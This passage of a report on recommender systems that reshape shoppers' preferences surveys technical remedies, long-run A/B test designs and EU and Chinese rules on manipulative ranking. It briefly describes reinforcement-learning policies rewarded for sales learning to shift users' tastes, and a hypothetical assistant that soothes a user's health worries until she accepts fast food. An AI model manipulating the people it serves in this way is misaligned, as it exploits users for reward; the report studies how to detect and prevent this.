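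Ashton and Franklin like the idea of penalising the wrong kind of change, but object to defining natural change as what random pages would produce. A random marketplace page would mostly show things the shopper has no use for. It would also shape tastes towards whatever sellers happen to list, so a catalogue full of premium brands would make a drift towards premium brands look natural. Initial preferences are suspect too, since earlier policies may have shaped them before the log began. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe how to infer a person's initial preferences from later behaviour and simulate forward from there.

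### Shortening the horizon

A platform can avoid needing most of these methods by rewarding only the current page or visit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* why this often helps. A policy trained over two visits can't learn a strategy that needs three, and a short horizon may end before the reward gained from influencing the user makes up for the reward lost in doing so, as a one-visit horizon does with the premium item.

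They also prove a general version for users whose tastes can change once and never change back. If the changed user is worth more per step in the long run than the unchanged user could ever be, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon.

But a short horizon can also hide the later losses from influencing users. Their example is clickbait, and an exaggerated product listing works the same way. Suppose a trusting shopper spends 5 per visit when the exaggerated listing comes first and 4 when an honest one does. After one disappointment, those amounts drop to 3 and 2. A short-sighted policy always puts the exaggerated listing first because it brings in more on each visit, and it earns 17 over five visits. Always putting the honest listing first earns 20. A policy that planned over all five visits would put the honest listing first for four visits and the exaggerated one first on the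 last, when there are no later sales to lose, for a total of 21. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

In the 2022 simulation, the short-sighted policy produced 24% less engagement than the far-sighted policy and still shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though by less. In product search, a short-sighted policy loses the extra sales on later pages that made reinforcement learning attractive.

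### Removing credit for changed tastes

Farquhar and colleagues keep the long horizon but change what counts towards the reward. They call a part of the world "delicate", as a person's tastes are, if it is hard to specify what would be good for it and easy to harm it by deliberate influence. Their path-specific objective scores each action as if the user's tastes had developed the way they would have after some default action, so any reward that the policy gets through changed tastes no longer counts.

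Engineers have to choose the default. They can simulate tastes under a policy they trust, assume a rule for how tastes usually develop, or freeze tastes as they are now. With frozen tastes, the premium item scores 3 + 3 = 6 against the basic item's 8, so the policy shows the basic item. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 objective still includes some credit for changed tastes, so the premium item kept the higher score under a small penalty.

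Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss of reward with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. Taking the long way round earns a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. Path-specific scoring calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. It gives up nine-tenths of the reward, as its designers intended. In the news simulation described in the previous section, accuracy barely fell, and computing the new objective added less than 15% to training time.

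The remedy fails when accidents are common. If the person falls into the river by chance, the agent takes the short path, so an agent that sometimes acts at random will occasionally push someone in and then benefit. Ranking policies also try things at random to learn. If a policy happens to show a shopper the premium item and the shopper's taste changes, the policy takes the new taste as its starting point and exploits it, just as it would if an advertisement had caused the change.

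The objective is also hard to compute for real people. No experiment can measure it beyond a single step, because it combines what happens after a shopper sees an item with the tastes the same shopper would have had without seeing it. Engineers need a simulator to estimate it, and the estimate depends on the simulator's assumptions.

### Holding preferences steady

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make stability itself the goal. They represent a person's preferences p and each item q as arrows of length one. The person's affinity for an item, written p·q, is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. After the person consumes an item, their preferences become

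p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one

where η is how easily the item influences them. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

In this model, even the best available item shifts a person's tastes unless it matches them perfectly. Suppose the closest item lies 30° from someone's tastes and η is 0.1. After the system has shown it ten times, the gap is about 12.5° and the affinity has risen from 0.87 to 0.98. A platform that tracked ratings would conclude that its recommendations were improving.

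Dean and Morgenstern propose choosing at random among several items whose effects on a person's tastes cancel out. Showing two items equally often, one 30° to each side of the person's tastes, keeps those tastes near where they began. But affinity then stays around 0.87, whereas it would approach 1 if the person were shown only one item.

The guarantee holds for people who become less impressionable over time, and it requires the platform to know their initial tastes. The platform can infer those tastes from people's reactions, but each item it shows to do so changes the tastes slightly.

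Limiting preference changes also depends on which items are in the catalogue. If the only two items lie 60° to either side of a person's preferences, showing them equally often doesn't prevent a change. The item shown first shifts the person's preferences towards it and weakens the effect of the other, and the person ends up liking one and disliking the other.

A policy that succeeds in holding tastes at their starting point could also be unwelcome, because it would pull back someone who was learning to like less sugary drinks. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, instead look for a resting point that balances clicks against consumption of harmful content. In a film simulation that started from real data, their policies did better than the alternatives at keeping clicks high and harmful consumption low together.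 Someone still has to label the harmful items, which is easier for dangerous goods than for expensive goods that shoppers might develop a taste for.

### Asking people which changes they want

Ashton and Franklin argue that no causal analysis can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones, because the difference depends on the user's meta-preferences. They propose that a system predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers. The system could also show people what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it.

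People also care how their tastes change. Someone might be glad to develop a taste for good coffee on a tasting course but resent acquiring it from a shopping feed.

Ashton and Franklin's proposal is untested, so its cost is unknown. If 40% of shoppers in the two-visit example agreed to see the premium item, average sales would fall from 9 to 8.4. Interrupting shoppers to ask for their agreement might cost more than that.

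A system might influence people's meta-preferences, as noted earlier, and the way it asks about them can also affect the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Wording could matter too, since "Would you like to discover better brands?" and "May we show you more expensive products until the price seems normal?" could describe the same policy. But meta-preferences tend to be more stable than preferences, so even imperfect answers should be a better guide than clicks to which changes people welcome.

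### Recommending nothing

A system can also hold back when a recommendation is unlikely to help. Uğurel and Yabe test two rules for this in their simulation of leisure outings. U is the benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there:

- Recommend only if the probability that U is at least zero reaches a threshold α.
- Recommend only if expected regret stays within a set limit, as described earlier.

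The simulation followed 250 travellers for 60 days, with results measured on the last day. Average utility per trip was 0.052 with no recommender, 0.089 with an ordinary one, 0.231 under the first rule with α at 0.6, and 0.242 under the best version of the regret rule. The ordinary recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than their own choice would have, compared with 32.2% under the first rule and 31.3% under the regret rule.

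The drawback for the platform is that it makes fewer recommendations. The first rule withheld 62% of them and the regret rule 45%, compared with 33% for the ordinary system. Too much caution also hurts users. At an α of 0.9, the system withheld every recommendation, so travellers had to choose for themselves and were worse off on average than with the ordinary recommender.

The first rule also ignores the size of the harm. A product with a 70% chance of a benefit of 2 and a 30% chance of a loss of 6 passes at α = 0.6, although on average it leaves the buyer 0.4 worse off. The regret rule would count the full loss.

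Neither rule limits changes in taste. Both rely on what the user is likely to enjoy now, so if months of exposure have made someone want the premium item, both may approve it. A shop could still use them to decide when to leave a feed slot empty or not suggest a query. Shoppers can often return a product, as Uğurel and Yabe point out, but a wasted trip can't be undone, so a shop could reasonably set a lower threshold than for trips.

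### Who decides which changes are acceptable

All these remedies require someone to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences count when they change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. The assistant can follow either her earlier request or her later one. If its training rewards her eventual satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with the fast food.

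The paper compares eight ways to settle which tastes should count, and finds a problem with each:

| Tastes used to evaluate an outcome | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Those the person started with | Can lock people in or make them unhappy later |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
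| Those at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Those at each moment, one step at a time | Misses delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| One set that someone selects as correct | Somebody has to select it |
| Every set the person might come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Serving only a user's starting tastes can leave them worse off, though this problem is less obvious than the others. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

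The last row is the paper's own proposal. A policy passes if it is at least as good as having no system, judged by every set of tastes the person could develop. The system may influence the person's tastes, but only if the person would approve of the influence both before and after. Showing a keen cook a better knife might pass, but the premium item wouldn't if the shopper would originally have considered the money wasted.

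More data would not settle the disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves, which remains even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows exactly what the person would want in every state. They also show that the same numbers can fit influence that seems sinister or kind, depending on the story attached to them. The figures for the premium item would fit an overpriced brand and well-made shoes that outlast three cheap pairs equally well.

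The platform should not make this choice alone, because it earns money from some changes and can pick a baseline that makes them look natural. The shopper has the best claim to decide. If a change could be harmful and hard to reverse, the shopper's view beforehand should carry more weight, because the influence has not yet affected it. Shoppers can't be asked about each of thousands of small changes, so a published limit seems more practical for those. Kanwal and Tran propose capping both the change from any single step and the total over time, compared with a reference policy. The cap on the total matters most in a shop, where small effects can add up.

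### Checks a shop could run now

Several of these ideas work as checks even if a platform never trains on them:

| Check | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Track how each shopper's purchases change | Dated purchases with categories, prices and ratings |
| Rescore a proposed policy with tastes frozen | Every page displayed, the choices made, the policy version in use, and a tested choice model |
| Compare policies trained over different horizons | The same records, linked across visits |
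| Ask a sample of shoppers about changes in their buying | Survey answers linked to purchase histories, with varied wording |
| Review recommendations that the model rated as doubtful | Predicted benefit at the time, then returns, complaints and later ratings |

For the first check, *MEMOIR* (2026) provides measures computed from Amazon reviews. One compares the mix of product categories in neighbouring periods, using a divergence that is zero when the mixes are identical and grows as they become more different. Another is the share of items in each period that are new to the user. These measures detect change from any cause, including a new baby or job, so attributing a change to the policy requires a randomised comparison.

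The second check gives the most direct answer. If the premium policy's predicted sales are 9 with changing tastes and 6 with frozen ones, a third of its predicted sales depend on changing the shopper's tastes. Engineers should calculate this share separately for different groups, since an average can hide the targeting of particular groups. They should also repeat the check with several choice models and baselines, and be wary of any policy that passes under only one model or baseline.

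If a policy trained over ten visits shows a shopper very different products from a policy trained over one, someone should examine the difference. The ten-visit policy may be showing honest listings that earn trust, or it may be repeatedly showing expensive brands.

Some people should take the survey before a policy changes and again months later. If they take it only afterwards, a shopper whose sense of a fair price has shifted may sincerely report that nothing is wrong.

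Many shops already have records of purchases, returns and ratings. They are less likely to have saved the displayed pages and policy versions, which they can't reconstruct later.

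## Testing in live traffic whether shoppers are better off

The checks described so far mostly rely on a model of what shoppers want. An A/B test can show that a ranking policy caused a difference without such a model. It assigns shoppers to the new or old policy at random, so any difference between the groups in purchases, returns or complaints that is too large to be due to chance must come from the policy. This holds only if the policy one group gets does not affect the other group's results, a condition statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption.

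Many of the tests in earlier sections lasted a week or two and measured clicks and sales. They can show whether a policy increases sales during the test, but returns, regret and changed habits take longer to appear.

### What a week is too short to show

The American furniture retailer Wayfair ran a much longer test. From January 2020 to December 2021, it showed some of 9 million shoppers rankings tailored to their browsing and the rest a list of bestsellers. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, looked at people who had bought dining chairs. Seven days after the first purchase, the two groups were about equally likely to have bought again. By 30 days the personalised group was slightly ahead, though by less than two standard errors, and by 500 days its odds of a repeat purchase were 3.9% higher. Shoppers often buy one or two chairs and order the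 rest later, so a repeat purchase is a reasonable sign that the first chairs suited them. A one-week test would have missed this benefit, and it would miss a slow harm just as easily.

The first days of a test can also mislead. People may click on an unfamiliar layout out of curiosity, a novelty effect that fades. They may take weeks to react to a worse service, as in Microsoft's experiment with degraded search results. Engineers can check for both by plotting the difference between the groups against the number of days since each shopper first saw the new policy. If a gain shrinks from 5% in the first week to 1% in the fourth, 1% is the better forecast.

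To measure slower effects, a platform can keep a small holdout group on the old policy. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, which ran for 60 days on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the test. Netflix had tested each change separately, but the holdout measured their combined effect. Subscribers with the updated recommender watched more, and their viewing was less concentrated on the most popular titles.

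A shop could use the same design to measure returns and prices. Suppose ten successive changes each raise what people pay for comparable goods by 0.3%. The test of each change might not detect a rise that small, but by the end the holdout group would be paying about 3% less than everyone else. The holdout would not show which changes caused the difference.

Long tests also lose track of people. Among Wayfair's dining chair shoppers, 38% logged in at least once, the site recognised another 38% from cookies, and it never recognised the remaining 24%. A returning shopper whom the site doesn't recognise may end up in the other test group, which makes the groups more alike and hides both benefits and harms. The results also need to include people who stop visiting, because if a policy drives away the shoppers it disappoints, those who remain will look more satisfied than before.

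### A sleep campaign that kept people up

After a long test, engineers can give both groups the same policy again and see whether a difference remains. If it does, the test had a lasting effect, though not necessarily on the users.

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips in which they told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the ranking scores of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the clips appeared in their feed.

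In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks after the boost ended. These effects are large given that only 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

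Luo and colleagues call their explanation "forced exploration". The recommender's estimates of some users' interest in celebrities were too low, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected few reactions that could have corrected the mistake. The campaign was meant to reduce viewing, but it produced those reactions and so gave the recommender the data it needed to increase viewing. The recommender then gave celebrity videos more weight.

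The change in later recommendations supports this account, but some users may also have formed a habit of watching late. To separate the two, the platform could have shown both groups the same non-personalised feed for a few days. Any difference in viewing that remained would have come from the users rather than the recommender's records. The study mainly measured hours of use and the types of video watched, so it can't show whether people enjoyed the extra viewing or regretted it the next morning.

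A shop could make the same mistake. If it promoted guides to repairing old kettles, its recommender might learn who is interested in kettles and show those people new ones.

### Amazon's two tests of one change

The system in the video campaign learned mainly about individual users. A product search system also learns about combinations of query and product, such as how often people who search for "cola" click on a particular bottle. Amazon normally uses these records to rank products for everyone, including both groups in an A/B test. *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) shows how much this can distort a test's result.

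They tested a change that gave new products more exposure. A new product has no clicks, so it ranks low and then gets few clicks because it ranks low. Amazon's existing system started each new product with an assumed click rate. The change added a bonus for uncertainty:

estimated click rate = (α + m) / (α + β + n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2(α + β + n + 1)))

n is the number of times the product has appeared for the query, and m is the number of clicks. The constants α and β set the assumed starting rate, and δ sets the size of the bonus. If α = 2, β = 38 and δ = 0.9, a product that has not yet appeared gets a rate of 5% plus a bonus of 3.6 percentage points. After 1,000 appearances and 50 clicks, the rate is still 5%, but the bonus has shrunk to 0.7 points.

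When Amazon randomised by user, the treatment group tried out the new products and the system recorded which ones people clicked on. The control group's rankings used the same records, so the successful products moved up there too. In a second test, Amazon randomised by query, so everyone who typed a given query got the same method. What the system learned about a query then mostly affected rankings in only one group.

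| Change, with 95% confidence interval | Randomised by user | Randomised by query |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | −0.02% (−0.21% to 0.17%) | +0.66% (0.28% to 1.03%) |
| Purchases of new products | +0.48% (−0.24% to 1.21%) | +2.21% (0.23% to 4.19%) |

The intervals for all purchases don't overlap, which is good evidence that the user test missed a real gain. The comparison for new products is less conclusive because its intervals overlap.

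The query test was less precise, with an interval for all purchases about twice as wide, because a few popular queries account for much of the traffic. Musgrave and colleagues reduced noise by predicting each query's purchases from its earlier record and measuring how far actual purchases differed from the prediction.

Shared click records can hide harm as well as benefit. Suppose a new policy promotes products with misleading photographs. Shoppers click on these products, so the products' recorded click rates rise and the control group's ranking promotes them too. A user-randomised test could then show no difference between the groups because the policy had made both worse off.

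Query randomisation has the opposite weakness. A shopper who makes several searches will probably see results from both methods. If the new method disappointed shoppers and they bought less the next month, sales would fall for both methods. Musgrave and colleagues suggest running both kinds of test where practical.

### When sellers change their prices

Sellers can also react to a new ranking policy, and a hotel's price on a travel site is normally the same for both groups in a test. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) used Expedia data to model how people search for hotels and how hotels set prices, then simulated a switch to personalised rankings. With prices fixed, consumer surplus rose by 2.3% of booking revenue. Once hotels adjusted their prices, it fell by 5%, while hotel profits rose by 4.9% and bookings fell by 4.5%. Consumers lost nearly twice as much as hotels gained. Hotels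 charged more because personalised rankings sent them better-matched guests who were willing to pay more.

Greminger found little conflict between revenue and welfare in Expedia data, but held prices fixed. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* suggests that personalised rankings may encourage higher prices when software sets them. If products are ranked by each shopper's tastes, a price cut moves a product up the page less, so sellers have less reason to make one. The loss Kaye reports comes from a simulation, but an ordinary A/B test could not rule it out.

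A platform could observe price changes directly by applying one policy to every hotel in some cities, or every product in some categories, and comparing prices there with prices in the rest.

| What to randomise | What the test can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pages or sessions | Immediate clicks and sales | Effects that build up over several visits |
| Shoppers | Returns, regret and changed habits | Effects of shared records and prices |
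| Queries | What the system learns about products | Effects on a shopper's other searches |
| Cities or categories | Sellers' price changes | Small effects, because there are few units |

### Whether personalised rankings have helped shoppers

Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) provide some of the best field evidence on shoppers' welfare in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*. They used a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for every shopper who saw it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) identify the retailer as Wayfair in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*.

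Donnelly and colleagues found that shoppers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. Either could be a bad sign, so they also estimated consumer surplus. They found that personalisation raised it substantially, even though the retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit. Uğurel and Yabe note that the study found the gains were unevenly distributed.

Logs don't record surplus, so Donnelly and colleagues inferred it with a model of search and rankings. Such models treat choices as evidence of value. If a shopper passes over a chair at 260 for one at 280 with a better back, the better back is presumably worth at least 20 to her. The number of products people open before they stop also indicates how much effort it takes them to look at each one.

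Suppose the bestseller list leads a shopper to a chair worth 300 to her, priced at 260. Inspecting a product takes effort equivalent to spending 2, and she inspects five, so her surplus is 300 − 260 − 10 = 30. With a personalised ranking, she inspects eight products and pays 280 for a chair worth 330 to her, so her surplus is 330 − 280 − 16 = 34. She is better off by 4, even though she searched more and spent more.

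The weakness of this method is that it assumes people's choices accurately reflect what is valuable to them. It would count Anwar and colleagues' novelty gadget as valuable, along with any premium brand that people want only because a policy kept showing it to them.

Korganbekova and Zuber's test measured some outcomes that don't depend on this assumption. People in the personalised group had 1.9% lower odds of using a filter and took about 3.6% fewer days to buy, though the second result is borderline. This suggests personalisation saved them some effort.

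Korganbekova and Zuber report 10% fewer returns, but only for purchases of products that the algorithm had picked for that shopper. When people in the personalised group bought other products, they returned them about as often as the control group did. Shoppers were not assigned at random to buy a personalised product, so those who did may have returned fewer because they were surer of what they wanted.

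Buyers in the personalised group also paid 0.5% more per item and bought 0.9% more items. Wayfair's profit from these buyers did not rise significantly, so there is little sign that the algorithm steered them towards high-margin products. But the figures don't show whether buyers paid more for better chairs or for similar ones.

Korganbekova and Zuber also modelled what would happen if browsers deleted shoppers' histories after seven days of inactivity. Personalisation would get worse, and estimated consumer welfare would fall from $25 to $18. Shoppers who respond strongly to price would lose the most, so personalisation may be particularly useful to people on a tight budget.

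Removing personal data had a much larger effect at Alibaba. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes an experiment with 555,800 customers in which the company stopped using personal data to choose home page recommendations for some of them. According to a summary by the business school USC Marshall, the click-through rate fell by 75% and the value of purchases by 81%. Niche merchants suffered more than others.

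One reason for the difference is probably that a Wayfair shopper looking at dining chairs has already told the site what they want, while a shopper on a home page hasn't entered a query. The Alibaba test is strong evidence that personal data makes a feed more relevant. But Korganbekova and Zuber point out that it ran for only seven hours, so it can't show how many of the missing purchases people made later, or how many they would have regretted.

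Evidence from films is also mixed. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing Netflix's recommender with a popularity list would reduce engagement by 12%, and that most of the gain from recommendations comes from matching titles to the right people. They make no precise claims about the value to users. *Welfare Properties of Recommender Systems* used experimental data to simulate several ways of ordering recommended films. In the simulations, ordering films for profit gave consumers 8% less surplus than ordering them for consumers' benefit.

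Personalised rankings seem to serve shoppers better than a bestseller list, at least while prices stay the same. But the shopping experiments compared personalised rankings with unpersonalised ones, so they can't show whether a policy that plans over a whole session or several visits is better for shoppers than a simpler personalised ranking. To find out, a shop would need to test the two against each other and measure more than sales.

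### A plan with limits set in advance

The plan below uses five measures. In the last column, "could be" means that the 95% confidence interval includes a change that large. The limits are examples. A shop should set its own before the test starts, because a good sales figure makes it tempting to relax them later.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Do not launch if |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate | Share of purchases returned within 60 days | The rise could be 10% or more |
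| Regret | Share of surveyed buyers who, a month after delivery, would not buy the item again at that price | The rise could be 3 percentage points or more |
| Relative price | Price paid divided by the median price of comparable products available that day | The rise could be 1% or more |
| Time to a satisfactory purchase | Share of all shoppers who, within two weeks of their first search, buy something they keep and don't regret | The fall could be 2% or more |
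| Results for heavy spenders | The same four measures for the top 5% of shoppers by past spending | Any result crosses its limit |

Relative price, the price paid divided by the median price of comparable products, helps to distinguish better products from more expensive ones. If someone pays 45 for a kettle when comparable kettles have a median price of 38, the relative price is 1.18. Korganbekova and Zuber identified similar chairs by comparing their photographs, but a shop would also need to match materials, features and ratings.

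The fourth measure includes people who never buy, since leaving them out would make a policy look faster if slow searchers gave up. It counts only satisfactory purchases because pressure can make people buy sooner. The shop will have to estimate this measure from the people who answer the survey. It should define heavy spenders by what they spent before the test, because the policy may change how much people spend.

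To work out how many purchases the return-rate check needs, the shop can use this formula for each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the usual return rate and d is the largest acceptable rise. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives a policy with no effect on returns an 80% chance of passing. Korganbekova and Zuber's estimates imply a return rate of about 6.1% under the bestseller ranking. A 10% rise would be 0.61 percentage points, so:

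n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.061 × 0.939 / 0.0061² ≈ 24,000 purchases

This assumes that returns are independent across purchases, but some people return things more often than others. If each buyer makes three purchases and the correlation between returns by the same buyer is 0.2, the number of purchases required in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, to about 34,000. If one shopper in ten buys something during the test, each group needs about 113,000 shoppers.

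Ruling out a 2% rise in returns takes 25 times as many purchases as ruling out a 10% rise. If heavy spenders make a fifth of all purchases, checking them separately requires at least five times as many shoppers. The regret survey is easier to run. With a usual regret rate of 15%, the shop needs about 2,200 answers from each group, which takes 22,000 invitations per group if a tenth of buyers reply.

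A policy also has to pass every check. If the first four were independent and each had an 80% chance of passing a policy with no effect, that policy would pass all four only 41% of the time. Raising each check's chance to 95% would bring this to 81% but require about two-thirds more data.

Suppose that after eight weeks of purchases and 60 days of waiting for returns, sales are up by 2% and the return rate has risen from 6.1% to 6.4%. With the sample calculated above, the confidence interval for the rise in the return rate is −0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The interval includes rises above the limit of 0.61 points, so the shop should delay the launch and collect more data. But if regret among heavy spenders has risen by 6 points, with an interval of 4 to 8, the harm is clear and the shop should stop the launch, whatever happened to sales.

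The test should also stop if total sales rise but the number of satisfactory purchases per shopper clearly falls. This comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, not just those who bought something, because a policy that persuades more people to buy also changes who the buyers are.

If the policy passes, the shop should keep a holdout group on the old policy for at least a year and track the same measures throughout. Eight weeks is too short to show whether shoppers gradually accept higher prices as normal.

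## Meeting the legal duties on ranking, addictive design and manipulation

A shop has no general legal duty to run a test like this or show that its ranking policy leaves shoppers better off. But a platform that ranks products in the EU must explain how it does so, and the largest platforms must also assess and reduce the harm their rankings could cause. China bans recommendation algorithms that induce addiction or excessive consumption. In the United States, the allegations in the main case about product rankings have not been proven.

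| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Anyone who sells to consumers | In coordinated cross-border cases, 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned |
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | In force | Online platforms, with extra duties for those with 45 million monthly EU users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
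| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force since February 2025 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) | In force | A few "gatekeepers", including Amazon's marketplace | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Anyone who sells to consumers | 6% of worldwide turnover in large-scale cases |
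| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since March 2022 | Online services that use such algorithms in China | 100,000 yuan under the rules themselves |

### What EU law already requires

The DSA covers any system that ranks products on an online platform, including in search results. Article 27 requires platforms, except small firms, to state in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in deciding what users see, and why. They must also describe any options for changing those criteria.

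This duty suits a fixed formula better than a learned policy. Taobao's 2018 policy chose 27 new weights for each page, so a notice listing price, ratings and past sales would have been true but of little use to shoppers. It would have been more useful to disclose that engineers trained the policy to maximise sales. Article 27 doesn't mention training objectives, but the objective arguably explains why the criteria have the weights they do, so a careful company would disclose it.

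Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, which roughly means using personal data to predict someone's preferences or behaviour. This limits the data the policy can use about the shopper, but not what it is rewarded for. A policy that used only the query and the pages displayed so far could still maximise GMV. Turning off profiling may also make the results less relevant, as Alibaba's home page experiment suggests.

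Articles 34 and 35 come closest to regulating the reward. The largest platforms must assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The assessment must cover risks to consumer protection and of serious harm to physical or mental well-being, including how the recommender's design contributes to these risks. The platform must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them, which can include changing the recommender. For example, if engineers added a bonus for quick return visits, the platform should assess whether the bonus encourages compulsive use. It might then reduce the bonus or limit it to products that people need often.

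Amazon asked the EU's General Court to cancel its status as a very large platform, arguing that marketplaces don't create systemic risks. The court rejected the request in November 2025, partly because marketplaces can spread illegal products and harm consumers.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation is harder to apply. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Distorting people's behaviour can be the system's objective or just its effect, and the company need not have intended the harm. It is unclear whether a policy that found a trick by trial and error is "purposefully" manipulative. According to the Act's introductory text, ordinary, lawful commercial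 practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. An ordinary GMV ranking would probably fall outside the ban, but a shopping assistant that concealed a product's dangers to secure an order would be much more likely to fall within it.

The DMA bars gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar products from other sellers. If a platform earned a higher margin on its own products, a policy rewarded for the platform's profit could break this rule without anyone intending it. Franck and Peitz conclude that the DMA constrains how gatekeepers design recommenders but does not regulate their power to steer users as such. They point out that ranking consists of continuous design choices rather than separate acts, which makes it hard to police case by case after the fact.

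### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission argues that the directive predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the rules would start to apply 12 months after the law entered into force, a short time for a law that would require so many companies to redesign their interfaces.

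Article 10 would ban traders from designing, organising or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA already has a similar rule, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by consumer and data protection law. The new rule would apply to every trader with an online interface. A blacklist would ban some practices in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to it. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product is almost sold out.

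The package would also ban drip pricing, in which a shop hides fees until checkout, according to drafts seen by the news agency AFP (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Drip pricing raised StubHub's revenue in its 2015 experiment. A policy rewarded for sales might favour hidden fees, but the ban would forbid the shop from using them.

Article 17 concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users switch these features off. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) reports that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design"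 in their operative provisions.

Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders would not have to collect extra data to check this. The article covers prices, not the order in which products appear. Suppose a ranking policy puts a cola priced at 30 first for people who rarely compare prices, and one priced at 20 first for everyone else. Each cola still has the same price for every shopper, so Article 13 probably wouldn't apply.

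### Whether the proposal reaches the reward

In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission proposes rules on "spending-maximising practices", but the articles on these practices concern purchases in games and apps, not policies trained to maximise GMV. For example, they would require games to show the real-money price of items sold for virtual currency. The features that commentators list under Article 17 are mostly visible to users, so a shop could let shoppers switch off endless scrolling and still use the same reward to choose the products on each page.

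A regulator could still try to reach the reward indirectly:

- Article 10 covers how a trader "operates" an interface as well as how it designs one. A ranking policy decides what the interface displays, so ranking might count as part of operating it.
- The general ban on unfair practices, carried over from the directive, is not limited to interfaces. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, explain that Article 3(3) would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A regulator could therefore challenge a policy that unfairly keeps people scrolling, even if they buy nothing.
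- Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. This could matter if a shop offered an off switch and then retrained its policy to recreate the effect of the feature.

These arguments seem plausible, but the proposal deals with interfaces much more directly than with ranking objectives. Lawmakers who want to cover objectives would do better to name them than to leave the question to the courts. They could, for example, treat a ranking policy trained to maximise time spent or return visits as a feature under Article 17. A single off switch would then cover the objective, and the shop would have to offer a policy trained on something else.

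Shoppers who are easy to influence may also fall outside the protection for vulnerable consumers. Sibony and colleagues welcome the proposal's inclusion of vulnerability caused by personal circumstances as well as by age or disability. But the circumstances must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A shopper who buys more when tired or lonely might not meet that test, even though a reinforcement learning policy could learn to recognise the pattern.

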